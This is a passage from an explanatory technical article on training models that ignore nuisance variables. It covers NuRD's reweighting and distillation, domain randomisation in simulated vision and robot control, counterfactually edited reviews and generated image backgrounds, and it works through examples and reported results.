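Cross-fitting prevents memorisation from distorting the weights. It splits the training data into several parts, called folds, and computes the weights in each fold with a network trained on the others. Since that network was not trained on the borders it scores, its probabilities can reflect only patterns that recur across folds. The probabilities can still be badly calibrated. If the true probability of "cow" given a sandy border is 0.1 and the network outputs 0.001, a cow on sand gets a weight of 500 instead of 5 and may dominate the training.

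#### Generating the randomised data instead

A variant of NuRD generates new data instead of weighting the existing examples. It trains a generative model, a network that produces an input from a label and a nuisance, to approximate $p(x \mid y, z)$. It then draws labels from $p(y)$, draws nuisances from the training set independently of the labels, and generates an input for each pair. These examples form a dataset drawn from an estimate of $p_{\perp}$.

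The difficulty now lies in the generator. The classifier can't learn any detail of the animal that the generator fails to reproduce, and the generator has few examples of rare combinations, such as cows on sand, to learn from. The next section covers other ways of producing new data, by simulation or by editing existing images.

### When the weights are enough

In some problems the weights solve the whole problem, at least with unlimited data. Makar and colleagues assume that the label affects the input only through some stable part $x^*$, such as the animal's shape, and that one can recover $x^*$ exactly from the input. Then $p(x \mid y, z) = p(x^* \mid y)\, p(x \mid x^*, z)$, and under the randomised distribution

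$$p_{\perp}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y)\, p(x^* \mid y) \sum_{z} p_{\mathrm{tr}}(z)\, p(x \mid x^*, z).$$

The sum does not depend on $y$, so it does not affect the prediction. The best predictor on randomised data therefore uses only $x^*$, and its error is the same in every member of the family.

Schrouff and colleagues state a similar condition in terms of the training data. They divide the input into a part related only to the label, a part related only to the nuisance, and a part related to both. Balancing is sufficient if the label-only part is independent of the nuisance given the label, and the rest of the input is independent of both the label and the label-only part given the nuisance.

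The researchers tested this on MNIST digits with a band of red or blue noise across the top. The task was to tell small digits from large ones, and the noise colour was strongly linked to the label in the original training data. A network trained on those data was 71.7% accurate on images in which colour and label were independent, and only 38.0% accurate on the worst combination of colour and label. Balancing the data raised these figures to 88.0% and 83.6%. They could then no longer predict the colour from the network's internal representation better than chance.

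### Features that mix label and nuisance

Suppose that the only available feature equals 1 if a picture contains a cow, grass or both, and 0 otherwise. In randomised data, the four combinations of animal (cow or camel) and background (grass or sand) are equally common. Three of them give a 1, and two of those three contain a cow, so the best predictor gives "cow" a probability of 2/3 when the feature is 1 and 0 when the feature is 0.

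This predictor uses the background even though the background alone no longer predicts the animal. Among pictures where the feature is 1, all of those without grass show a cow, but only half of those with grass do. The nuisance and the label are independent across the whole dataset but dependent once the feature is known. Statisticians call such a feature a collider because it has two separate causes.

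The harm appears when the link reverses. If cows mostly stand on sand and camels on grass, the feature is nearly always 1, and the predictor still gives pictures of camels a 2/3 probability of being "cow". Once fewer than about 11% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the average log probability it assigns to the true label is lower than that of a constant guess of 1/2.

Schrouff and colleagues built a version of this problem by making the noise above each digit depend on whether the label or the nuisance was 1. A network trained on balanced data was 90.3% accurate on more data of the same kind, but only 67.2% accurate overall and 0% on the worst group when the test images no longer entangled the two factors. This test is harsher than one within the nuisance-varying family, because disentangling the colour also changes how the label and nuisance produce the image. Adding a penalty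 that made the predictions independent of the nuisance within each class markedly improved performance on the worst group, which balancing alone had not done.

#### An example with exact numbers

Puli and colleagues use a Gaussian example in which one can calculate everything. The second number in each pair of brackets is a variance:

$$y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(ay,\ 0.5), \quad x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(y - z,\ 1.5), \quad x_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(y + z,\ 0.5).$$

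The number $a$ sets how the nuisance $z$ and the label are related, so each value of $a$ defines one environment. At $a = 0$, the nuisance and the label are independent. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ both mix the label with $z$, but $z$ enters them with opposite signs, so it cancels in the sum $x_1 + x_2$.

The best predictor at $a = 0$ that uses both inputs has mean $(6x_1 + 10x_2)/23$ and variance 7/23. It gives more weight to $x_2$ because $x_2$ is less noisy. Because the weights are unequal, the nuisance $z$ does not cancel, and the predicted mean is $(16y + 4z)/23$ plus noise.

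A natural measure of success is the gain in average log probability over a predictor that ignores $x$ and always outputs $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$. The unit is the nat, and a gain of 0.59 nats means that the density given to the true label is typically $e^{0.59}$, or 1.8, times as high. For the predictor fitted at $a = 0$, the gain in an environment with link $a$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{23}{7} + \tfrac{1}{2} - \frac{(7 - 4a)^2 + 112}{322}.$$

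This equals 0.59 at $a = 0$ and is negative when $a$ is above about 5.6 or below about −2.1. Puli and colleagues give different thresholds in their appendix because they treat the errors in $x_1$ and $x_2$ as independent, although both contain $z$.

The sum $x_1 + x_2$ equals $2y$ plus noise of variance 2. A predictor based on it gains $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3$, or 0.55 nats, for every value of $a$. The table compares these two predictors with ERM trained on both inputs at $a = 2$.

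| Link $a$ in the test environment | ERM trained at $a = 2$ | Both inputs, fitted at $a = 0$ | $x_1 + x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −15.02 | −0.90 | 0.55 |
| −2 | −6.41 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0 | −1.01 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 6 | −4.15 | −0.15 | 0.55 |

Randomising removes most of the damage seen with ERM. The predictor fitted at $a = 0$ even beats $x_1 + x_2$ when $a$ lies between about −0.2 and 3.7, so randomising is the better choice if the link stays within that range, but only $x_1 + x_2$ protects against an arbitrary link.

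How much protection randomising gives also depends on how widely the nuisance varies. NuRD keeps the training distribution of $z$, which at $a = 2$ has a variance of 4.5, far more than the 0.5 assumed above. When $z$ varies this much in the randomised data, any influence it has on the prediction adds more error, so the best predictor weights the two inputs almost equally. This predictor does worse than one that ignores $x$ only when $a$ is above about 30 or below about −11.

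### Uncorrelating representations

The sum $x_1 + x_2$ has a property that the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ lacks. Under the randomised distribution, once one knows the sum, learning the nuisance says nothing more about the label. Puli and colleagues call any representation $r(x)$ with this property uncorrelating:

$$y \perp z \mid r(x) \quad \text{under } p_{\perp}.$$

They prove that a predictor built on such a representation is never worse than ignoring the input, whatever the link between nuisance and label. The argument is short. If $r$ is uncorrelating, $p_{\perp}(y \mid r)$ is the same as $p_{\perp}(y \mid r, z)$. Since $y$ and $z$ are independent under $p_{\perp}$, Bayes' rule then gives

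$$\frac{p_{\perp}(y \mid r)}{p(y)} = \frac{p(r \mid y, z)}{p_{\perp}(r \mid z)}.$$

The left-hand side compares the probability that the predictor assigns to a label with how common that label is. Averaging its logarithm over an environment $D$ gives the predictor's gain there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \frac{p_{\perp}(y \mid r)}{p(y)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p_D(y,z)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(r \mid y, z)\,\|\,p_{\perp}(r \mid z)\big)\Big].$$

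KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. A change of environment alters how often each pair $(y, z)$ occurs, and so how much each divergence counts in the average, but an average of non-negative numbers is always non-negative. If a representation is not uncorrelating, the first equation fails and the guarantee no longer holds, as both examples above show.

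Being safe does not make a representation useful. One that outputs zero for every input is uncorrelating too, and so is the difference $x_2 - x_1$, which equals $2z$ plus noise and contains no information about $y$. (Up to scale, the sum and the difference are the only uncorrelating linear combinations of the two inputs.)

Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues gives a criterion for choosing among uncorrelating representations. Suppose one of them is so complete that, once it is known, no other uncorrelating representation adds anything about the label under $p_{\perp}$. Then it performs at least as well as every other uncorrelating representation in every environment of the family. It also carries the most information about the label under $p_{\perp}$, and any uncorrelating representation that carries as much performs equally well in every environment. A learner can therefore use randomised data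 to try to find the best uncorrelating representation for unseen environments, by looking for the most informative one.

The theorem does not give conditions under which such a complete representation exists. *Meta Learning not to Learn* (McConnell, 2025), which extends NuRD to families of related tasks, leaves these conditions to future work. The comparison also covers only uncorrelating representations. In the Gaussian example, a predictor outside this set does better for moderate values of $a$.

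### Distillation

The second half of NuRD searches for this representation with neural networks. Let $r_\gamma$ be a representation with weights $\gamma$ and $p_\theta(y \mid r)$ a predictor on top of it. The obvious objective rewards accurate prediction under $p_{\perp}$ and penalises the information that the nuisance still adds:

$$\max_{\theta, \gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{p_{\perp}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid r_\gamma(x))\big] - \lambda\, I_{p_{\perp}}\big(y; z \mid r_\gamma(x)\big).$$

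The symbol $I$ is mutual information, the number of nats that one variable provides about another. It is zero exactly when they are independent.

Optimisation can get stuck at a local maximum of this objective. *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution* (Puli, 2024) plots the objective for linear representations in the Gaussian example. The best solutions are multiples of $x_1 + x_2$, but multiples of $x_2 - x_1$ form a lower peak. Adding a small multiple $\delta$ of $x_1 + x_2$ to $x_2 - x_1$ raises the information about the label by $\delta^2/2$ and the penalty by $\lambda\delta^2/2$, to leading order at $a = 0$. If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, every small step towards $x_1 + x_2$ therefore makes the objective worse, so gradient-based training can settle on a representation of the nuisance.

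NuRD therefore uses a stronger penalty, which asks for the representation and the label together to be independent of the nuisance:

$$\max_{\theta, \gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{p_{\perp}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid r_\gamma(x))\big] - \lambda\, I_{p_{\perp}}\big([y, r_\gamma(x)]; z\big).$$

By the chain rule for mutual information, the new penalty equals $I(r; z) + I(y; z \mid r)$. The added term $I(r; z)$ is large for $x_2 - x_1$, which consists mostly of the nuisance, so the penalty no longer favours keeping that representation. When the penalty is zero, $p(r \mid y, z)$ does not depend on $z$. The joint distribution of representation and label is then the same in every member of the family, so any predictor built on $r$ has the same accuracy in all of them.

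#### Why independence from the nuisance alone is weaker

Makar and colleagues penalise only the dependence between $r$ and $z$ in the weighted data. A feature can avoid this penalty even if its relationship to the label changes with the nuisance. Suppose a hospital has two scanners, half the patients are ill, and each scanner images half of the ill and half of the healthy. On the first scanner, a bright spot appears for every ill patient and no healthy one. On the second, which inverts most of its images, the spot matches the disease only 10% of the time. The spot appears in half the images from either scanner, so it is independent of the scanner. It matches the disease 55% of the time across both scanners, but only 10% of the time in a hospital that has only the second.

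The joint penalty excludes this feature because, among ill patients, a bright spot always appears on one scanner and rarely on the other. Makar and colleagues show that if their penalty keeps the remaining dependence on the nuisance below $\tau$, the loss in any member of the family exceeds the loss on randomised data by at most $2\tau$. But this guarantee assumes that the label is a function of the representation, and the label is not a function of the bright spot.

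Joint independence can also force a representation to discard useful information. If the nuisance is fog that completely hides the animal in a picture, no representation can depend on the animal in fog. Joint independence requires $p(r \mid y, z)$ to be the same in clear weather, so the representation would have to discard the animal there too. The plain uncorrelating condition would allow a representation that records the fog, and the animal whenever it is visible.

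#### The critic

Mutual information is hard to compute for images, so NuRD estimates it with an additional network called a critic. The critic receives triples of label, representation and nuisance. Half of them are real triples from the randomised data, and in the other half, the nuisance comes from a different, randomly chosen example. The critic learns to output the probability $c$ that a triple is real. For the best possible critic,

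$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = \log \frac{p_{\perp}(y, r, z)}{p_{\perp}(y, r)\, p_{\perp}(z)},$$

and the average of this quantity over real triples is exactly the mutual information in the penalty. If the critic cannot beat guessing, $c$ is 1/2 everywhere and the penalty is zero.

With the feature "cow or grass", camels with a value of 0 are always on sand, and camels with a value of 1 are always on grass. The critic can detect this dependence because both combinations are twice as common in the real triples as in the shuffled ones, so the best critic gives them a probability of 2/3 of being real. Cows have a value of 1 on either background, so the best critic gives them a probability of 1/2. Half the real triples show camels, so the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, or 0.35 nats. The feature supplies only 0.22 nats about the label, so a representation with no information scores better than this feature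 under NuRD's objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.62.

Each round of training first updates the critic's estimate for the current representation, then updates the representation and the predictor to improve the objective. When the data are reweighted, the weights apply to both the prediction loss and the critic's training. This procedure resembles the domain-adversarial training described earlier, except that the critic also receives the label and is trained on data in which the label and nuisance are independent.

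A critic that misses some dependence underestimates the penalty and leaves part of the nuisance in the representation. McConnell found this in simulations with two features like $x_1$ and $x_2$, where the less noisy one was an easy shortcut. Giving the network a useful fact about the task as an extra input improved its predictions when the nuisance and label were related as in training, but worsened them when that relationship changed. This trade-off disappeared when McConnell fixed the representation at $x_1 + x_2$, so nuisance left in the learned representation probably caused it. It also disappeared when the critic received the same fact.

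The strength of such a penalty has to be chosen without data from the test environment. Makar and colleagues first measure the weighted penalty on held-out training data and reject every model for which it differs significantly from zero, then choose the most accurate remaining model. Because the weighted data approximate an environment without the spurious correlation, this avoids the difficulty that IRM had on Colored MNIST, where training accuracy favours models that use colour.

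### Results on images

Puli and colleagues tested NuRD on three image tasks. In each, the nuisance matched the label in 90% of the training examples, and the test data reversed this relationship. Unlike the original, their version of Colored MNIST has only one training environment, so IRM would have no other environment to compare it with. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird. The third task is to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital collections.

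| Task | Nuisance given to NuRD | ERM, test accuracy | NuRD, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour | 10% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | Border of the picture | 66% | 83% |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | Image outside the lungs | 37% | 61% |

NuRD used the nuisance only in training. At test time it received the ordinary image, just as ERM did.

On Colored MNIST, ERM relied almost completely on colour, and its accuracy fell to the share of test images in which colour still agreed with the label. NuRD reached 75%, the highest accuracy possible from the digit alone. This is the easiest of the three tasks for NuRD. Digit and colour are separate properties of the image, so by Makar and colleagues' argument, the weights should be enough without distillation.

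The other two tasks are harder because the border only partly describes the nuisance. Water can also surround the bird in the middle of the picture, and a scanner can leave traces inside the lungs. For Waterbirds, Puli gives a gold-standard accuracy of 90%, so NuRD recovered about 70% of the accuracy ERM had lost. On the X-rays, ERM did worse than chance. NuRD's 61% is a large improvement but still far too low for a diagnosis.

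These comparisons do not separate the effect of the weights from that of the penalty. They also test a complete reversal of a known nuisance, which is the kind of shift the method was designed to handle. Puli also varied the relationship between nuisance and label in the test data for Waterbirds and the X-rays. ERM's accuracy fell quickly as that relationship moved away from the one in training, while NuRD's did not.

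## How can the nuisance be randomised by creating new data?

Reweighting only changes how much existing examples count, so it cannot add a cow on sand to a dataset that has none. Researchers can instead create the missing examples by simulating them or editing real ones. The generative variant of NuRD does this with a network fitted to the training data. The methods below rely more on outside sources, such as a physics engine, a human editor or a large pretrained image model.

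They follow the same recipe as NuRD, but may draw the nuisance from any distribution $q(z)$ that ignores the label:

$$y \sim p(y), \qquad z \sim q(z), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid y, z).$$

This $q$ can include textures or friction levels that no real environment has. The label must still be correct for the new input, and each method ensures this differently.

| Method | Random | Fixed | Why the label is true |
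|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated camera images | Textures, lights, camera, clutter | Shape and size of the object | The simulator placed the object |
| Simulated robot control | Masses, friction, delays, sensor noise | The task | The simulator computes the reward from true positions |
| Synthetic brain scans | Contrast, resolution, distortion | The type of tissue at each point | The image comes from the label map |
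| Edited text | The label, which the editor reverses | Everything else in the text | A person rewrote the text to fit |
| Replaced backgrounds | The background | The object's pixels | The object is still there, and software checks for it |

### Simulated images

Domain randomisation means training on simulated data whose nuisance properties change at random. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to 1997, when Jakobi proposed completely randomising the parts of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomising the rest.

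Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used randomised simulated images to train a network to find an object on a table from one camera image. For each training image, the simulator randomly chose new positions, textures, lights and distracting objects, and moved the camera by a few centimetres. The textures were plain colours, gradients and chequered patterns, with no attempt at realism. The object's shape and size and the table's height stayed the same.

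On 480 real photographs the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot that used two of the most accurate detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. When Tobin and colleagues left distracting objects out of the training images, the error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, because the network had not learned to ignore clutter.

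The object's own colour was also random, so the detector could not use it. This removes a useful cue if the target is always red.

SynthSeg, which Billot, Greve and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes the same approach to segmenting brain scans, which means naming the brain structure at every point. The same tissue can look bright on one type of scan and dark on another, so a network trained on one type often fails on another. To create training images, SynthSeg starts from maps that already name the structure at every point. It deforms a map at random, fills in each structure with a random brightness, and then adds blur, uneven lighting and a random resolution. White matter may be brighter than grey matter in one training image and darker in the next, so the network has to rely on the shape and arrangement of the structures.

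Billot and colleagues tested the network, which had trained on no real scans, on 5,000 real scans of six types and ten resolutions. On T1-weighted scans, a common type of MRI, its average overlap with the reference segmentation was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A network trained on real T1-weighted scans reached 0.91 on them but did much worse on other types. Not knowing the scan type in advance therefore lowered the overlap on T1-weighted scans by about 0.03.

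### Simulated physics

In robot control the model is a policy, which chooses an action from what the robot observes. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They collected the physical properties of the simulator in a vector $\mu$ with 95 entries, drew a new $\mu$ for each attempt, and maximised the average total reward:

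$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi, \mu)}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big]\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ the distribution of properties, and $\tau$ the resulting sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. The reward $r$ is 0 when the puck is at the target and −1 otherwise. Under $\rho$, each part of the arm weighed between 0.25 and 4 times its default weight, and the puck's friction varied fiftyfold.

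| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomisation, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomisation, last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomisation, learned memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

There were few trials, but the gap between 0% and 67% is too large to be luck. Some properties mattered much more than others. Real-world success fell from 89% to 29% with a fixed delay between actions, to 25% without simulated sensor noise, and only to 64% with fixed masses for the arm.

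Memory helps because a robot should adapt to friction, whereas a classifier should ignore a background such as grass. If the puck sticks, a policy with memory can use how the puck has moved so far to adjust and push harder. When Peng and colleagues attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid, the policy still succeeded 91% of the time.

#### Robots in 2025 and 2026

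In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated the factors in more than 10,000 real trials. They used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and trained it on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks. Averaging their results over the tasks gives the following.

| Randomised in training | Average real success |
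|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Distracting objects | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

The most useful factor to randomise, table height, changes the movement that the robot has to make, which means that much of the benefit came from practice with varied situations and less from learning to ignore appearances. Changing the background at every frame, instead of once per attempt, added about six points. In a variant of the model, most of the improvement came from further training by trial and error in an unrandomised simulator, which raised real success from 5.6% to 33.4%. Adding randomisation raised it to 42.8%.

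Simulation makes it easy to generate more data. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot trained on 100 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded 43.3% of the time, slightly less than the 46.7% from 100 real ones. With 800 simulated demonstrations it reached 66.7%. But success rates depend heavily on the system and the tasks. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average of 35% for a robot arm, also from about 800 simulated demonstrations per task.

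Choosing better randomisation ranges can help as much as adding more data. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compares ways of choosing these ranges. On a stacking task, plain randomisation gave 88.5% success in simulation but 58.3% in reality. Ranges that adapt during training raised real-world success to 65.1%. The paper's own system, which uses a pretrained model to help tune the ranges, reached 85.7%, but it also uses different sensing from the other two.

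No range of random parameters helps if the simulator has the wrong equations. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe a four-legged robot for which randomising the physics was not enough until its engineers improved the motor model. Cloth is even harder to simulate. In an experiment they review, a policy trained with random visuals and physics succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest real task, but only 40% on diagonal folding and 47% on hanging.

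### Why an average over simulators can work in one real world

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove conditions under which the average above is a good guide. Suppose one of $M$ simulators behaves exactly like the real world, but nobody knows which. A policy's gap in a simulator is how much less reward it earns there than the best policy for that simulator.

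Suppose some policy has a gap of at most $C$ in each of the $M$ simulators, so its gaps add up to at most $MC$. The domain-randomised policy has the highest average reward, so its gaps also add up to at most $MC$. Since no gap is negative, the domain-randomised policy's gap in the real world is at most $MC$.

It remains to find a policy that does reasonably well everywhere. Such a policy needs memory, because it has to learn about its surroundings as it acts. Chen and colleagues construct one and conclude that over $H$ steps the gap is at most of order

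$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}.$$

The loss per step therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{H}$. $D$ is an upper bound on the average time it takes to get from any state to any other. Assuming that $D$ is finite excludes mistakes that cannot be undone, such as pushing the puck off the table. Without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$.

With continuous properties such as friction, there are infinitely many simulators and the chance of drawing exactly the right one is zero, so the bound divides by the probability of drawing one close to reality. If ten properties vary independently and uniformly, doubling every range makes that probability 1,024 times smaller and this part of the bound 1,024 times larger. A wider range is more likely to include the real world, but less of the training happens near it. However, the bound describes the worst case, and the puck experiment succeeded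 with 95 random properties.

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) points out that the known bounds on this gap require a finite set of actions, whereas most robots have a continuous range of movements.

A few recordings from the real system can replace guesswork about the ranges. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, fit a normal distribution over the simulator's properties to such recordings by maximum likelihood. They prove that the distribution narrows to the true values as data accumulates, provided that no other distribution explains the data equally well, so in the limit randomisation becomes ordinary calibration. For linear systems, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that randomising over a well-chosen distribution does no worse than calibration,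 and that the resulting controller improves at the best possible rate as real data accumulates.

### What a wide range costs

The earlier Gaussian example quantifies the trade-off. Its inputs are $x_1 = y - z$ and $x_2 = y + z$, each with added noise, with less noise in $x_2$. Suppose a researcher simulates $z$ independently of $y$ with some variance and fits the best predictor. The table gives the predictor's mean squared error when the nuisance in the test data has a variance of 0, 0.5 or 10. Ignoring both inputs gives an error of 1.

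| Variance of $z$ in the simulation | Test variance 0 | Test variance 0.5 | Test variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Extremely large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

As the simulated variance grows, the best predictor approaches $(x_1 + x_2)/3$, a multiple of the sum that was safe for every link between $z$ and the label. The only thing the researcher needs to know about the test conditions is which variable to randomise. This predictor's error is 22% higher than necessary if the nuisance turns out to be constant, and 10% higher if the nuisance has a variance of 0.5.

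This trade-off is possible only because the two inputs can be combined so that $z$ cancels. With $x_2$ alone, wide randomisation would push the weight on $x_2$ towards zero, and the predictor would come close to predicting the average. Randomising the nuisance more widely than it varies in reality can therefore replace knowledge of the test conditions when the input contains some feature free of the nuisance, or when a policy can infer the nuisance as it acts. Otherwise, the model loses useful signal along with the nuisance.

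*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a robot policy trained on widely different physics may become too cautious, choosing actions that are safe under all of them but slow or imprecise on the actual machine. It recommends measuring the important properties first and randomising what remains uncertain.

*AffordSim* (2026) tested a robot on putting a banana on a plate, with the objects placed within a 10 cm window. The best policy succeeded in 30% of trials when trained on the same 10 cm window and in 50% when trained on a 20 cm window. With a 30 cm window, the rate fell to 40%, although the number of demonstrations had more than doubled. Each setting had ten trials, so that drop represents only one more failure, and it is safer to conclude that the benefit had levelled off.

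Some policies also work in conditions outside the training range. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) trained policies to drive the more typical 80% of about 500 car models in a racing simulator, then tested them on the rest. On the long Nürburgring track, a policy without memory finished a lap with 96% of the familiar cars and 82% of the unusual ones. Their method, which infers the car's behaviour from the last 50 observations and actions, finished with 96% and 89%.

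Grooten and colleagues also gave one policy the true properties of each car. That policy completed a short dirt track with only 85% of the unusual cars, while the other policies completed it with at least 99%. Giving a model information about the test conditions is of limited use if it has never trained on anything like them.

Someone still has to decide when the range is wide enough. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) proposes widening it in steps. After each step, several networks estimate the value of the actions in a small set of real recordings, and training stops once their estimates agree closely enough.

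### Edited text

There is no simulator for film reviews, so Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton hired people to edit them (2020: *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*). Each worker received a review with its label and had to rewrite the review so that the opposite label became true, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes.

Here the editor changes the label and keeps the nuisance. A simulator does the reverse, but the effect on the data is the same. Every director, genre and plot now occurs once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so none of them predicts the label across the pairs. Nobody has to list the nuisances in advance, because the editors only have to recognise which words express the opinion.

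A recurrent network trained on the original reviews was 79.3% accurate on other originals and 55.7% accurate on edited ones. Training on both kinds raised these figures to 81.7% and 92.0%. But the edited reviews used for training and testing came from the same editing process, so this is weak evidence about accuracy on text from new sources.

Later tests were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, models trained on a dataset with edited examples generalised no better than models trained on an unedited one of similar size. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute such results to a lack of variety in the edits.

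Suppose reviewers show approval both by writing "great" and by mentioning that they saw the film twice. If an editor makes a review negative by only replacing "great" with "dull", the negative review still mentions the second viewing. In the combined original and edited data, seeing the film twice no longer predicts whether a review is positive, so the model learns to ignore a useful clue. The same happens to any feature the editors leave unchanged, whether or not it is really a nuisance.

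### Replaced backgrounds

Image generators can now do for photographs what the editors did for reviews, but they change the nuisance and keep the label. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, built a pipeline out of existing models. For each training photograph in Waterbirds it works as follows:

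1. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts text, receives the class name and draws a box around the bird.
2. The Segment Anything Model turns the box into a mask that covers only the bird's pixels.
3. The program inverts the mask, and the image generator FLUX.1-Fill paints a new background in the remaining area. It does this four times, from written descriptions of an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest.
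4. The program pastes the original bird back with slightly blurred edges.
5. The detector examines the result, and the program discards any image in which it no longer finds the bird.

Each new image keeps the label of the original photograph. Every bird gets two water and two land backgrounds, so background and species are independent among the generated images. The originals stay in the training set, so the share of birds on their usual background only falls from 95% to 59%. Balanced sampling removes the remaining correlation between background and species. The pixels inside the mask do not change, so a swimming posture might still reveal that the bird was on water.

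For MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats indoors and dogs outdoors, Yadav and colleagues departed from the recipe by giving cats outdoor backgrounds and dogs indoor ones. The generated images therefore reverse the link between animal and background, and only mixing them with the originals brings that link closer to zero.

Training has two stages. The first is contrastive, using pairs of images that show the same animal on different backgrounds. The second trains the classifier, at first with equal weight on each combination of class and background, then with group DRO. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three runs. NICO++ here means foxes and wolves in settings absent from both the training photographs and the descriptions.

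| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO, original images | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Best other method in the comparison | 92.4% | 78.3% | 87.3% |
| Full pipeline | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The pipeline is far better than ERM everywhere, but on Waterbirds and NICO++ it leads the best alternative by only 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. Without the contrastive stage, its accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, two points below group DRO on the original photographs. So adding images with new backgrounds was not enough to beat a method that only reweights the original ones. Most of the remaining difference came from how the network trained on the new images. Using the same learning rate for every layer lowered accuracy to 85.8%, a bigger drop than leaving out the contrastive stage caused.

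## When does randomising the nuisance fail?

Reweighting can break the link between a nuisance and the label only if the training data contain exceptions to that link, such as cows on sand. It also requires identifying the right nuisance, estimating the weights accurately and using a network that responds to them. Generated data can supply missing exceptions, but only if the generator is good enough.

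### Too few exceptions

Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, as are grass and sand, and that an animal stands on its usual ground with probability $p$. The weight $p(y)/p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y \mid z)$ is then $0.5/p$ for a usual picture and $0.5/(1-p)$ for an exception, and the average weight is 1. The effective share of the sample is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight:

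$$\frac{1}{p\left(\frac{0.5}{p}\right)^2 + (1-p)\left(\frac{0.5}{1-p}\right)^2} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{4p} + \frac{1}{4(1-p)}} = 4p(1-p).$$

| $p$ | Weight of a usual picture | Weight of an exception | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 5 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 50 | 4% |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 500 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.50 | no exceptions exist | nothing |

At $p = 0.999$, a dataset of 10,000 pictures has about ten exceptions, which together carry half the total weight. A single picture of a blurred cow on sand therefore carries about 5% of the total weight.

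The problem can also go unnoticed. A sample of 1,000 pictures at $p = 0.999$ has a 37% chance of containing no exceptions. Every picture then has the same weight, so weighted training is identical to ERM, and the usual formula for effective sample size gives the full 1,000. At $p = 1$ this happens every time. The data then contain no information about what a cow on sand looks like, so $p(x \mid y, z)$ is unknown for half the combinations of $y$ and $z$. NuRD's overlap condition rules out this case.

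Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured how ordinary training performs as exceptions disappear. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 91.9% when birds and backgrounds were independent in the training data, 73.8% when 95% of the birds were on their usual background, and 38.4% when all of them were. But when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, all three networks scored about 94%. Even the network trained without exceptions had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. It had been pretrained on a large general collection of photographs, which may have helped.

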